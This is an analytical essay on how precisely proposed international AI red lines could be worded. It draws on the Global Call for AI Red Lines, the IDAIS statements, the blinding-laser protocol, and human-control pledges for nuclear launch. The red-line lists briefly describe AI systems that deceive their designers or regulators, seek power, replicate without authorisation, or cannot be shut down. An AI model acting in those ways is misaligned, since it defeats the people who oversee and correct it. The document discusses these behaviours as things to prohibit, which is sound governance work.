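# How precisely proposed AI red lines can be defined

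## The proposed red lines and what a precise prohibition needs

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that its proponents consider unacceptable under any circumstances. Candidates include letting an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon and building a system that can copy itself without permission. Scientists and campaigners have proposed such prohibitions since at least 2018. They now agree fairly well on which dangers to cover, but much less on the wording that a treaty would need.

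### The Global Call and its examples

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a campaign that wants governments to agree on a set of international red lines by the end of 2026, "ensuring they are operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA); The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. The campaign's website now lists more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

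Governments are some way behind that timetable. On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026; Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A framework for managing risks is looser than a list of prohibitions and does not have to define any.

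The Call names no red line either. It describes dangers, from engineered pandemics to the loss of human control. The organisers give examples of red lines in the frequently asked questions (FAQ) on the campaign's website, but add that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats are to work out the definitions in later talks.

The current FAQ has ten examples. Six concern uses of AI:

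- giving AI systems nuclear launch authority
- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pass themselves off as human
- generating child sexual abuse material and manipulating minors
- superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations

Four concern behaviours:

- the uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents
- systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
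- systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation
- systems that nobody can shut down at once if control over them fails

The September 2025 list had eight entries. The organisers have since added the two on children and persuasion and expanded the one on cyber-offensive agents. The other seven original entries are unchanged. In 2025 the cyber entry covered agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The 2026 version adds a minimum list of what this includes, such as mass social-engineering attacks that novices can run and the discovery of unknown software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This is more specific, but negotiators would also have to define who counts as a novice and whose patching cycle sets the pace.

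In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading scientists, convened in Beijing, hosted by the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the attendees. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines, on autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. The last would forbid a system from consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four. The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Four of the five lines depend on a qualifier with no numerical threshold: a system must not "unduly" increase its power, "substantially" help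 weapon designers, cause "serious" financial losses or "consistently" deceive.

Later meetings have not closed that gap. The Call's organisers report that the same six risk domains kept coming up in six workshops across five countries. But naming a domain does not specify what is prohibited, so two governments can both want offensive cyber on the list and still disagree about which systems to ban.

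### Uses and behaviours, conduct and capabilities

The FAQ's division of red lines into uses and behaviours is common in this literature. A use red line limits what people may do with an AI system. A behaviour red line limits what the system itself may do or be able to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of an expert council including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes different enforcement for each. Governments would police uses mostly after the fact, with penalties, as they police other human conduct. Behaviour red lines would add design requirements that apply before anyone deploys the system.

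The same harm can lead to a red line on use or on behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance as an example. A use red line constrains the system's owner by forbidding people to deploy AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even though the system may be able to do it. A behaviour red line constrains the developer, who must build a system that refuses to track the owner's neighbours even when the owner has an innocent reason for asking.

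The distinction between conduct rules and capability thresholds matters at least as much for drafting. Somebody breaks a conduct rule by an identifiable act or omission. For example, when an official hands launch authority to a machine, the act has a date and a person responsible. A capability threshold takes effect when tests show that a system is able to do something, such as replicate itself. Testers have to elicit this behavior, which may never occur outside a laboratory.

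The FAQ's distinction between uses and behaviours does not always match the distinction between conduct and capability. The FAQ lists superhuman persuasion under uses, but that prohibition applies only to systems whose persuasive abilities demonstrably exceed those of human experts, which must be determined by testing. It lists cyber-offensive agents under behaviours, but it would prohibit their release, which is human conduct. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Extreme risks from AI* combines the two kinds of prohibition when it describes the Call as seeking prohibitions on what an AI system "may be built or used to do".

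A rule against an ability and a rule against an action can differ by only a few words. In the IDAIS Beijing text, a system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless a human explicitly approves and assists. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the line without "be able to", so that no system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The shorter wording allows a company to build a system that could copy itself, as long as it never does so without approval, whereas the longer wording puts the company in breach as soon as the system has the ability.

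*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined existing rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. It found that prohibitions there address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They argue that, as a result, regulators can act only after harm occurs. Three-quarters of the binding instruments also never define general-purpose AI, the broad class of models that raises most of these concerns. Definitions appear mainly in guidance and strategy documents, where imprecision does little harm. Existing law therefore gives treaty drafters many descriptions of prohibited conduct to draw on, but few definitions.

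### The complaint of vagueness

In an online forum discussion in 2025, soon after the launch, a critic told the organisers that their examples sounded like "generic targets for AI regulation". The critic argued that a red line needs a clear, identifiable threshold, and that crossing it has to lead to drastic action. Almost nothing on the list had such a threshold, in the critic's view. AI systems already impersonated people, governments already used AI for mass surveillance, and the line on weapons of mass destruction had arguably been crossed. Models kept improving on tests of self-replication, but no particular level of performance stood out as the threshold.

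The critic then made up three red lines in the same style. The first would prohibit AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population, the second would prohibit systems that communicate anything inaccurate, and the third would prohibit systems that take water from communities short of it. The critic said that all three were terrible policies and that nothing in the Call's definition ruled them out.

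Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was a lead organiser of the Call, answered that the breadth was deliberate and that even the core team had been unsure how to word particular lines. Segerie thought some of the candidates would have done more harm than good, and that including any one of them in the statement would probably have killed the project. Segerie also denied that the Call was generic, because it asks for an international agreement, for hard prohibitions where other proposals only require testing, and for action on named risks.

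Segerie conceded that red lines on behaviour have a troublesome grey area, but argued that the lack of a natural threshold is no reason not to set one. Regulators in nuclear power and aviation settle on a tolerable chance of catastrophe, say one in 10,000 a year, and it hardly matters that they could have chosen one in 100,000 instead. An AI treaty could do the same, and leave the figures to a technical body that revises them as the science changes.

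That reply addresses half of the complaint. An arbitrary number is tolerable when everyone agrees what it measures. Nuclear engineers may disagree over one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, but they are discussing the same quantity and have methods for estimating it. "Significantly improving themselves" does not yet refer to any such quantity. A technical body can update a figure only after the treaty defines what to measure.

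The two sides also meant different things by a red line. The Call's organisers mean a prohibition, while the critic meant a tripwire, a limit that sets off a response when it is crossed. Field, Douglas and Krueger also used the second meaning when they interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, defining a red line for them as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments. Their interviewees were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured transparency measures. Vagueness is a bigger problem for a tripwire than for a prohibition, because courts can refine a loosely worded prohibition case by case, but developers or governments need to know on the day whether an event calls for an emergency response.

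The World Economic Forum paper proposes that a good red line should have three properties. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should hold across contexts, places and times. Ideally, compliance would also require real engineering from developers, well beyond a simple output filter. The paper acknowledges that several of its own examples fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intent and background knowledge. Defamation and discrimination mean different things in different jurisdictions.

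The article on the OECD site goes further and describes a procedure. Drafters fix two boundaries, one where the behaviour is definitely acceptable and one where it is definitely not, and then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. This answers the critic's point about natural thresholds fairly well, because the procedure does not need one. The article applies it to power seeking, which it suggests defining as any action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That definition still needs a lot of narrowing, because an assistant that installs a program at its user's request might fit it. According to the article, self-replication should be easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

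Experts who have tried this kind of narrowing report mixed results. The Future Society brought 76 of them together in London in December 2025, and its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes the difficulties they had. They struggled to define "material" manipulation. They also noted that AI systems already help train other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement will look arbitrary and someone will contest it.

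### Six questions for a prohibition

"Well defined" is itself a loose standard. It becomes more useful as six questions that the wording of any prohibition has to answer.

1. Whom does the rule bind? A treaty binds states, and states must then bind the companies, soldiers or users whose conduct matters.
2. What object does it cover? "AI system", "agent" and "weapon system" each take in a different set of things.
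3. Which act does it ban? Developing, possessing, releasing and using a system are separate acts, and a ban on one leaves the others lawful.
4. Where does the threshold lie? Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" mark the place where a threshold ought to be.
5. What does the rule exempt? Defensive research and accidents are the usual candidates, and a broad exemption can swallow the rule.
6. What evidence would settle a dispute? Two parties who disagree about a case should at least agree on which facts would decide it.

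These questions test whether a line is definable, meaning that informed people who had all the facts would sort nearly every case the same way. A definable line is verifiable only if outsiders can also get those facts. For example, a government could promise in clear words never to let software make a certain military decision, but foreign inspectors might never see the software.

The OECD site's article treats precise definition and compliance as separate challenges. The authors doubt that developers of today's large language models can prove that their systems will stay within a well-defined line ("probably they cannot"). They do not conclude that the line should move, because in their view the required level of safety depends mainly on what people need for their protection, not on whether developers can meet it.

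Problems of definition and verification are harder to separate in two cases. The first is the word "meaningful". The Future Society lists as a verification problem that it is hard to tell whether the person approving a weapon's action is merely rubber-stamping it. But a rubber stamp complies with a rule that requires only a person's approval. The inspector's problem arises when the rule requires approval of a certain quality, so it is partly a problem of defining that quality. The second case is the capability threshold. A test decides whether a system has crossed the threshold, so a flaw in the test is also a flaw in the definition.

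### The test applied to blinding lasers

Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans blinding laser weapons, shows what answers to the six questions look like and what drawbacks they have. The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons, and the current talks on autonomous weapons are also held under it. States adopted Protocol IV in Vienna on 13 October 1995. It entered into force on 30 July 1998 and has 109 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). It is a fair comparison for AI because it banned a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle. No treaty had done that since 1868, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a drafting history by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who followed the negotiations.

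| Question | Answer in Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The states that have joined. The duty to take precautions falls on the state, which must train its forces. |
| What object? | Laser weapons "specifically designed", as their sole combat function or one of several, to blind people permanently. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind glasses or contact lenses. |
| Which act? | Use and transfer. Production and stockpiling stay outside. |
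| Where is the threshold? | Irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, equivalent to acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale with both eyes. |
| What does it exempt? | Blinding as an incidental or collateral effect of legitimate military laser use, including use against optical equipment. |
| What evidence? | The purpose behind the weapon's design and the victim's eyesight. The text sets up no inspections and no procedure for disputes. |

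Delegates nearly failed to agree on which lasers to ban because of one adverb. The United States proposed "specifically designed" and explained that this would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon that could also disable a gunsight. Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC argued that a ban should not depend on an ambiguous word, and persuaded the delegates to write the American explanation into the article. This added two clauses that state what the adverb left unclear, which settled the dispute. Many AI proposals still need this kind of clarification.

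The article's eyesight figure is 20/200 on the Snellen scale, which means seeing at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200. The United States wanted a number so that states could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and proposed 20/400, a more severe loss of sight. Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, then told the delegates that acuity was the wrong thing to measure. It measures blur, because the World Health Organization's definitions of blindness grew out of work on cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Marshall recommended describing what the victim can no longer do. A few delegations still insisted on a figure, and one said its weapons designers needed it, so the article has both a description and a number. Delegates knew that the Snellen scale suited laser injuries badly, but kept it because it was the only internationally recognized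 measure. Anyone who bases an AI capability threshold on whichever benchmark happens to exist will be making a similar compromise, using a measure that may fit badly because it is available.

That precision narrowed the ban considerably. In 1994 Sweden had proposed banning any use of lasers against people that was meant, or could be expected, to seriously damage their eyesight. The ICRC had wanted to go further and prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Under the final text a laser that only dazzles is lawful, although Doswald-Beck points out that one that dazzles at a distance will blind permanently at closer range. Under the numerical standard, a soldier is not blind if he loses one eye but keeps good sight in the other, or if he loses much of his visual field but keeps his visual acuity. The delegates recognised that the standard did not cover loss of visual field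 and left the issue for a later conference.

Negotiators left production out of the ban for a different reason. Ten states wanted to include it, but four objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. "Produce" is as easy to define as "use", but it was omitted because of this concern about verification. A party to the protocol may therefore build and store a weapon that it may not use or transfer.

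The exemption is the least precise part of the text. Its main purpose is to let armies keep using lasers for range-finding and similar tasks. Britain and the United States feared that it did not protect soldiers enough, because a soldier who used an ordinary range-finder could still face war-crimes charges if someone was accidentally blinded, so the separate duty to take precautions falls on the state. Late in the talks, negotiators added the phrase about optical equipment to the exemption. The phrase makes sense for lasers used against cameras but not against binoculars, because the beam leaves the glass unharmed and blinds the person looking through it. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental, but this is an interpretation that the article does not state explicitly.

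States at first acted more strictly than the protocol's text required. The US Army had developed a laser system, mounted on an M16 rifle, whose stated purpose was to jam optical sensors. It could blind a person up to a kilometre away, and its makers might well have argued that the protocol's wording on optical equipment allowed it. The Pentagon cancelled it while the Vienna talks were still under way. A Chinese company, Norinco, had advertised a portable laser for injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers, and there were signs that it withdrew the product. Doswald-Beck concluded that states were following the protocol's general aim and not using its loopholes. The evidence for that view extended only to June 1996, two years before the protocol entered into force.

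## AI control of nuclear launch

A ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons probably has more support from the governments it would bind than any other proposed red line. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements, according to a factsheet by the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group (*"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026). But these statements are worded differently and cover different parts of the process that leads to a launch.

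### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the equipment, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, informs its leader and carries out the leader's orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes a head of state's decision to use nuclear weapons as the end of a long process involving many systems. Shanahan is a retired US lieutenant general and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. A response to an attack would go through roughly six steps, and AI could be used in each.

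1. **Warning.** Satellites and radars pick up what may be a missile launch. AI could find the signal in the sensor data faster than an operator.
2. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the warning is genuine and what is under attack. AI could combine the sources and estimate the chance of a false alarm.
3. **Advice.** Commanders present the leader with options, most of which planners prepared in peacetime. AI could rank those options or write new ones.
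4. **Decision.** The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and which option to order. AI could in principle make this choice.
5. **Transmission.** The order goes out to the forces as an authenticated message. AI could route it around damaged links or, if it held the codes, send an order of its own.
6. **Execution.** Crews check the order and launch. AI could replace the crew, or steer the weapon afterwards.

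Most discussion concerns the first three steps. In September 2025 Shanahan knew of no evidence that any nuclear-armed state planned to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. Six months later the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. Kimball (2026), the executive director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

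NC3 has no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, by Shanahan's account, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that in China the term refers mainly to the software used in command-and-control systems, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure from situational awareness to the direction of forces. A treaty that regulated "NC3" without defining it might therefore cover an early-warning radar in one country but not in another.

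### What governments have promised

The narrowest wording comes from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 meeting, where they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the fourth step but places no limit on the software that alerts the leader to an incoming attack or carries out the order.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already gone much further in August 2022, in a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and advice, and "executing" covers transmission and launch. But Su and colleagues point out that states have yet to specify which actions are "critical". Reporting an incoming missile presumably is,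 but it is much less clear whether software performs a critical action when it discards most of the sensor readings before an officer sees any. Shanahan notes that the paper never mentions AI, so its promise applies to older kinds of automation too.

The US Congress addressed how a launch decision is carried out, assuming that the President makes it. Under section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The word "positive" is useful because it rules out an arrangement in which the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The principle therefore requires a human in the loop, and a human on the loop would not be enough.

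In May 2026 the Trump administration promised in its national report to the NPT review conference that a human would always stay in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the Biden administration's policy, but the wording changed. Biden's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions, and the 2026 report omits that phrase. The new promise could be read as broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or as weaker, because a single person somewhere in the process might now satisfy it.

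Russia stated in its 2026 report that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned, with strict oversight by the country's top leadership. That could apply to all six steps but does not commit Russia to having a person at any particular one. France's report refers back to the 2022 promise. Britain has promised since 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons whatever AI it uses. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without specifying which are relevant. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would stay under human control, which may cover deployment and alert levels as well as use. Pakistan supports "meaningful" human control over decisions on use, adopting a contested term from the talks on autonomous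 weapons.

The most detailed text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025. Its first paragraph demands human "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. Its second urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt national policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The second paragraph comes closest to a red line, but it only recommends what states should declare, and the resolution as a whole is not binding. The first paragraph is also imprecise, because what human control means and what qualifies as oversight remain open questions, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

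The phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" is also imprecise. A warning system that detects missiles and summons the leader to an emergency conference has, in one sense, initiated a decision. The drafters presumably meant that a machine must not make the decision.

| Wording | Warning, assessment, advice | Decision | Transmission, execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
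| US, UK and France, 2022 | "Critical" actions only | Treated as a sovereign decision | "Critical" actions only |
| US statute, fiscal year 2025 | Not covered | Assumes that the President decides | Positive human actions |
| US national report, 2026 | Human in the loop | Assumes that the President decides | Human in the loop |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Human judgment "decisive", no step named | Same | Same |
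| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Control and oversight of NC3 | Same | Same, as far as NC3 extends |
| Resolution 80/23, "autonomously initiate" | Unclear | No autonomous initiation | Not covered |

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani report that France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in NC3, while Russia thought that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised human control over actions that inform nuclear decisions. Their votes against the resolution therefore do not show that they reject a human decision-maker, since their stated objection concerned AI in the steps before the decision.

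Su and colleagues report that officials from some non-nuclear states feared that a promise of human control might make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States therefore left the promise out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support. Resolution 80/23 addresses this concern by adding the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to its demands.

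The most recent official statement is also the vaguest. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This wording echoes the 2024 sentence but doesn't mention nuclear weapons or any decision.

### Hard cases

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. It entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in operation. Former Soviet officers have described how it works. The leadership switches it on during a crisis. Sensors then look for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory, such as seismic shocks and radiation, while the system checks whether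 it can still reach the General Staff. If it detects explosions and cannot make contact, it passes launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They can fire command rockets that fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. By these accounts, Soviet designers also considered a version without the duty officers, but the leadership rejected it.

In the version with officers, a human makes the final decision, so it would comply with the Biden–Xi wording if Russia had signed up to it. But a machine determines whether those officers get the authority to decide, which looks a lot like autonomously initiating a decision. Mennesson and Harjani define AI in this context as systems trained on large datasets, in contrast to systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Under that definition, the version without officers, a fully automatic Dead Hand built from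 1980s electronics, contains no AI, so a ban on launch decisions by AI would permit it. A ban on launch decisions by any machine would avoid this absurd result, and drafters would not have to define AI.

Leaders have long made arrangements for nuclear use in case they cannot be reached. President Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the President. British prime ministers write letters that submarine commanders are to open if an attack has destroyed the government. In both cases, the leader makes a decision in advance, and another person later judges whether the circumstances for acting on it have arisen.

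Software could take over the second person's job. Suppose a leader signs an order to retaliate if three cities are destroyed, and an AI system determines whether that has happened. The government could claim that a human made "the decision to use nuclear weapons" when the leader signed. A critic could reply that the leader only wrote a rule and the machine decided to launch. The 2024 wording supports either position. The US statute handles this case better because it requires a human action in carrying out the order, but a crew member who turns a key when the software signals would satisfy it.

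**AI early warning with minutes to respond.** Under a launch-on-warning posture, a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the first warheads land. The leader may have only minutes to decide, and the time can be even shorter between close neighbours. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

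If an AI system reports a nuclear attack and a leader orders retaliation half a minute later, nobody has broken the narrow rule, because the leader made the decision. But the leader may have contributed very little to it. People under stress tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgment (automation bias), and the leader would have had no time to check the report.

In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false. His case shows that a person can matter most at the assessment step. The Biden–Xi wording would let a state replace Petrov's post with software. The 2022 wording would probably keep a person in it, since few actions seem more critical to informing a decision.

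Treaty drafters could easily write a rule against all AI in early warning, but the rule might make people less safe. Scharre and Depp (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that AI could lower the risk of nuclear war if states use it properly, partly by improving detection. A better sensor system might have spared Petrov the false alarm.

**AI-generated menus of targets.** Kimball warns that leaders with little time could receive a menu of responses devised by algorithms. A leader who picks one of the options has made a decision, which is all the Biden–Xi wording requires. The American promise of a human in the loop is harder to apply. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association cites, requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". The leader has clearly authorised the strike, but it is doubtful that the leader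 selected the targets if software chose them and put them into packages that the leader saw only as titles. In current American practice, military commands nominate, vet and select nuclear targets, so a rule could require that people in those commands make the selection.

**Uncrewed delivery systems.** Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that travels without a crew. Autonomous steering alone does not distinguish Poseidon from existing weapons, because a ballistic missile also flies to its target without human help. If a person orders an attack on a named port and the vehicle then finds its own way there, a human has decided to attack. The machine makes that decision if it is on patrol with a warhead and attacks when it loses contact with headquarters. Resolution 80/23 may not cover the second case, because it regulates nuclear command, control and communications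 (NC3) systems, and the vehicle is a weapon. Pakistan complained in the debate that the resolution missed risks outside NC3.

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal, since no such system is thought to be in operation. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because states could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. This much broader ban would be easier to apply, but it would include drones that never carry a nuclear warhead. A rule about who orders the attack avoids this problem because it applies to a nuclear weapon on any platform.

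### What the narrow ban leaves untouched

In all but the most extreme versions of these cases, a leader or an officer still gives the order. Shanahan accepts that automating launch authority is among the gravest risks, but finds it "relatively easy to proscribe". The harder risks come from AI that influences the decision indirectly. An error in one model can pass into the next and grow. An intelligence analyst may use a chatbot to summarise reports, and the summary may reach the people who prepare nuclear options without anyone recording where it came from. Leaders might then not know that AI had influenced what they were told.

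*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that preventing an AI system from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real danger of unintended launch, and that promises of human control, on their own, offer "little more than an illusion of safety". It says the danger comes from false data, opaque models and operators who trust a system too much or too little, and that all of these remain when a human gives the order.

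This is a good argument against stopping at the narrow ban, but a weaker one against adopting it. A government that gave launch authority to software would add a danger that does not exist today, and governments would give up little by banning this if none plans to do so. The illusion of safety does harm only if the ban replaces other measures. Several people have proposed such measures, some of which would be much easier to define than others.

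**Physical separation.** Kimball proposes that AI used in early warning and launch systems stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Engineers can describe this requirement exactly, because it depends on whether the AI's output has any path to the launch equipment. Since authority is a legal power, "launch-control equipment" would be better wording. Drafters would also have to specify how the rule applies to shared networks, because the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. With those changes, separation is about as definable as the narrow ban, and arguably more so, because it doesn't require defining what counts as a decision. It would stop a software fault from directly triggering a launch, but it wouldn't stop a leader from ordering one by telephone after reading a false warning.

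In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball also calls for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions "leading to nuclear escalation". Such actions are harder to define, since almost any military action might lead to escalation. The permissive action link is a narrower model. This device prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

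**A ban on AI target selection.** Kimball would also forbid "AI-assisted software" for choosing the targets in nuclear war plans, or for choosing new ones once a nuclear war has begun. This is harder to define than the launch ban. Target lists are based on intelligence, and armed forces already use AI to find objects in images. If a model detects a missile launcher in a satellite photograph and an analyst adds the launcher to the list, it is unclear whether the selection was AI-assisted. The two-boundary method from the OECD site's article helps by identifying clear cases, such as a program that ranks targets and writes the strike plan, which is forbidden, and one that sharpens the photograph, which is permitted. A rule that software may not nominate or rank nuclear targets would settle many of the cases in between. It would still permit the model that detects the launcher, even though that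 model's mistakes could put a wrong target on the list.

Shanahan's own, more modest suggestion is that US leaders should require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI (models that write text or make images) in an assessment that supports nuclear options. This is a fairly clear conduct rule because a failure to disclose can be identified. But people can't disclose AI use they don't know about, and Shanahan expects AI-written material to enter nuclear planning without attribution.

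Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on a numerical limit for the risk of accidental nuclear launch, for instance below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation. The regulator sets the outcome and lets the operator decide how to achieve it.

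The calculation uses an event tree. Analysts begin with something that could start an accident, such as an AI system that reports missiles that do not exist. They estimate how often it happens, and then how likely each safeguard is to fail, given that the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying these figures gives the risk from that starting event, and adding the results for all starting events gives the total:

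annual risk = sum over starting events of (frequency per year × probability that every safeguard fails)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false report occurs once a year, backup sensors fail to detect the error one time in 1,000, operators then miss it one time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch one time in 100. The risk is 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000,000 a year, which is exactly the ceiling. If time pressure makes operators miss the error one time in 10, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000,000, ten times the ceiling, even though the number of humans in the loop is the same. The main attraction of the proposal is that a limit on risk reflects this increase, which a rule based on the number of humans would not. The ceiling also applies to both old and new technology, so it needs no definition of AI.

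The ceiling is harder to define than the narrow ban, even though it gives an exact figure. The parties would have to define "accidental". Saltini and Pan's example includes a launch that a leader orders deliberately on the basis of false data, but a government might count only launches that nobody ordered. The parties would also need to agree on how to estimate the probabilities. Engineers can test a reactor valve thousands of times, but nuclear crises are few, and nobody can repeat one to see how often a president believes a false alarm. If two governments calculated 1 in 20,000,000 and 1 in 20,000 for the same system, no observation would show which was right. Segerie's comparison between AI red lines and the risk limits for reactors has the same weakness.

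Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the technique handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own. That is a good reason for joint research on the method, but not yet a basis for a treaty obligation.

### The US–Chinese expert proposals of September 2026

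*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings shortly before the Trump–Xi meeting, contains proposals from two participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the American think tank and Tsinghua University in Beijing. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarizes them. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks by either country on the other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

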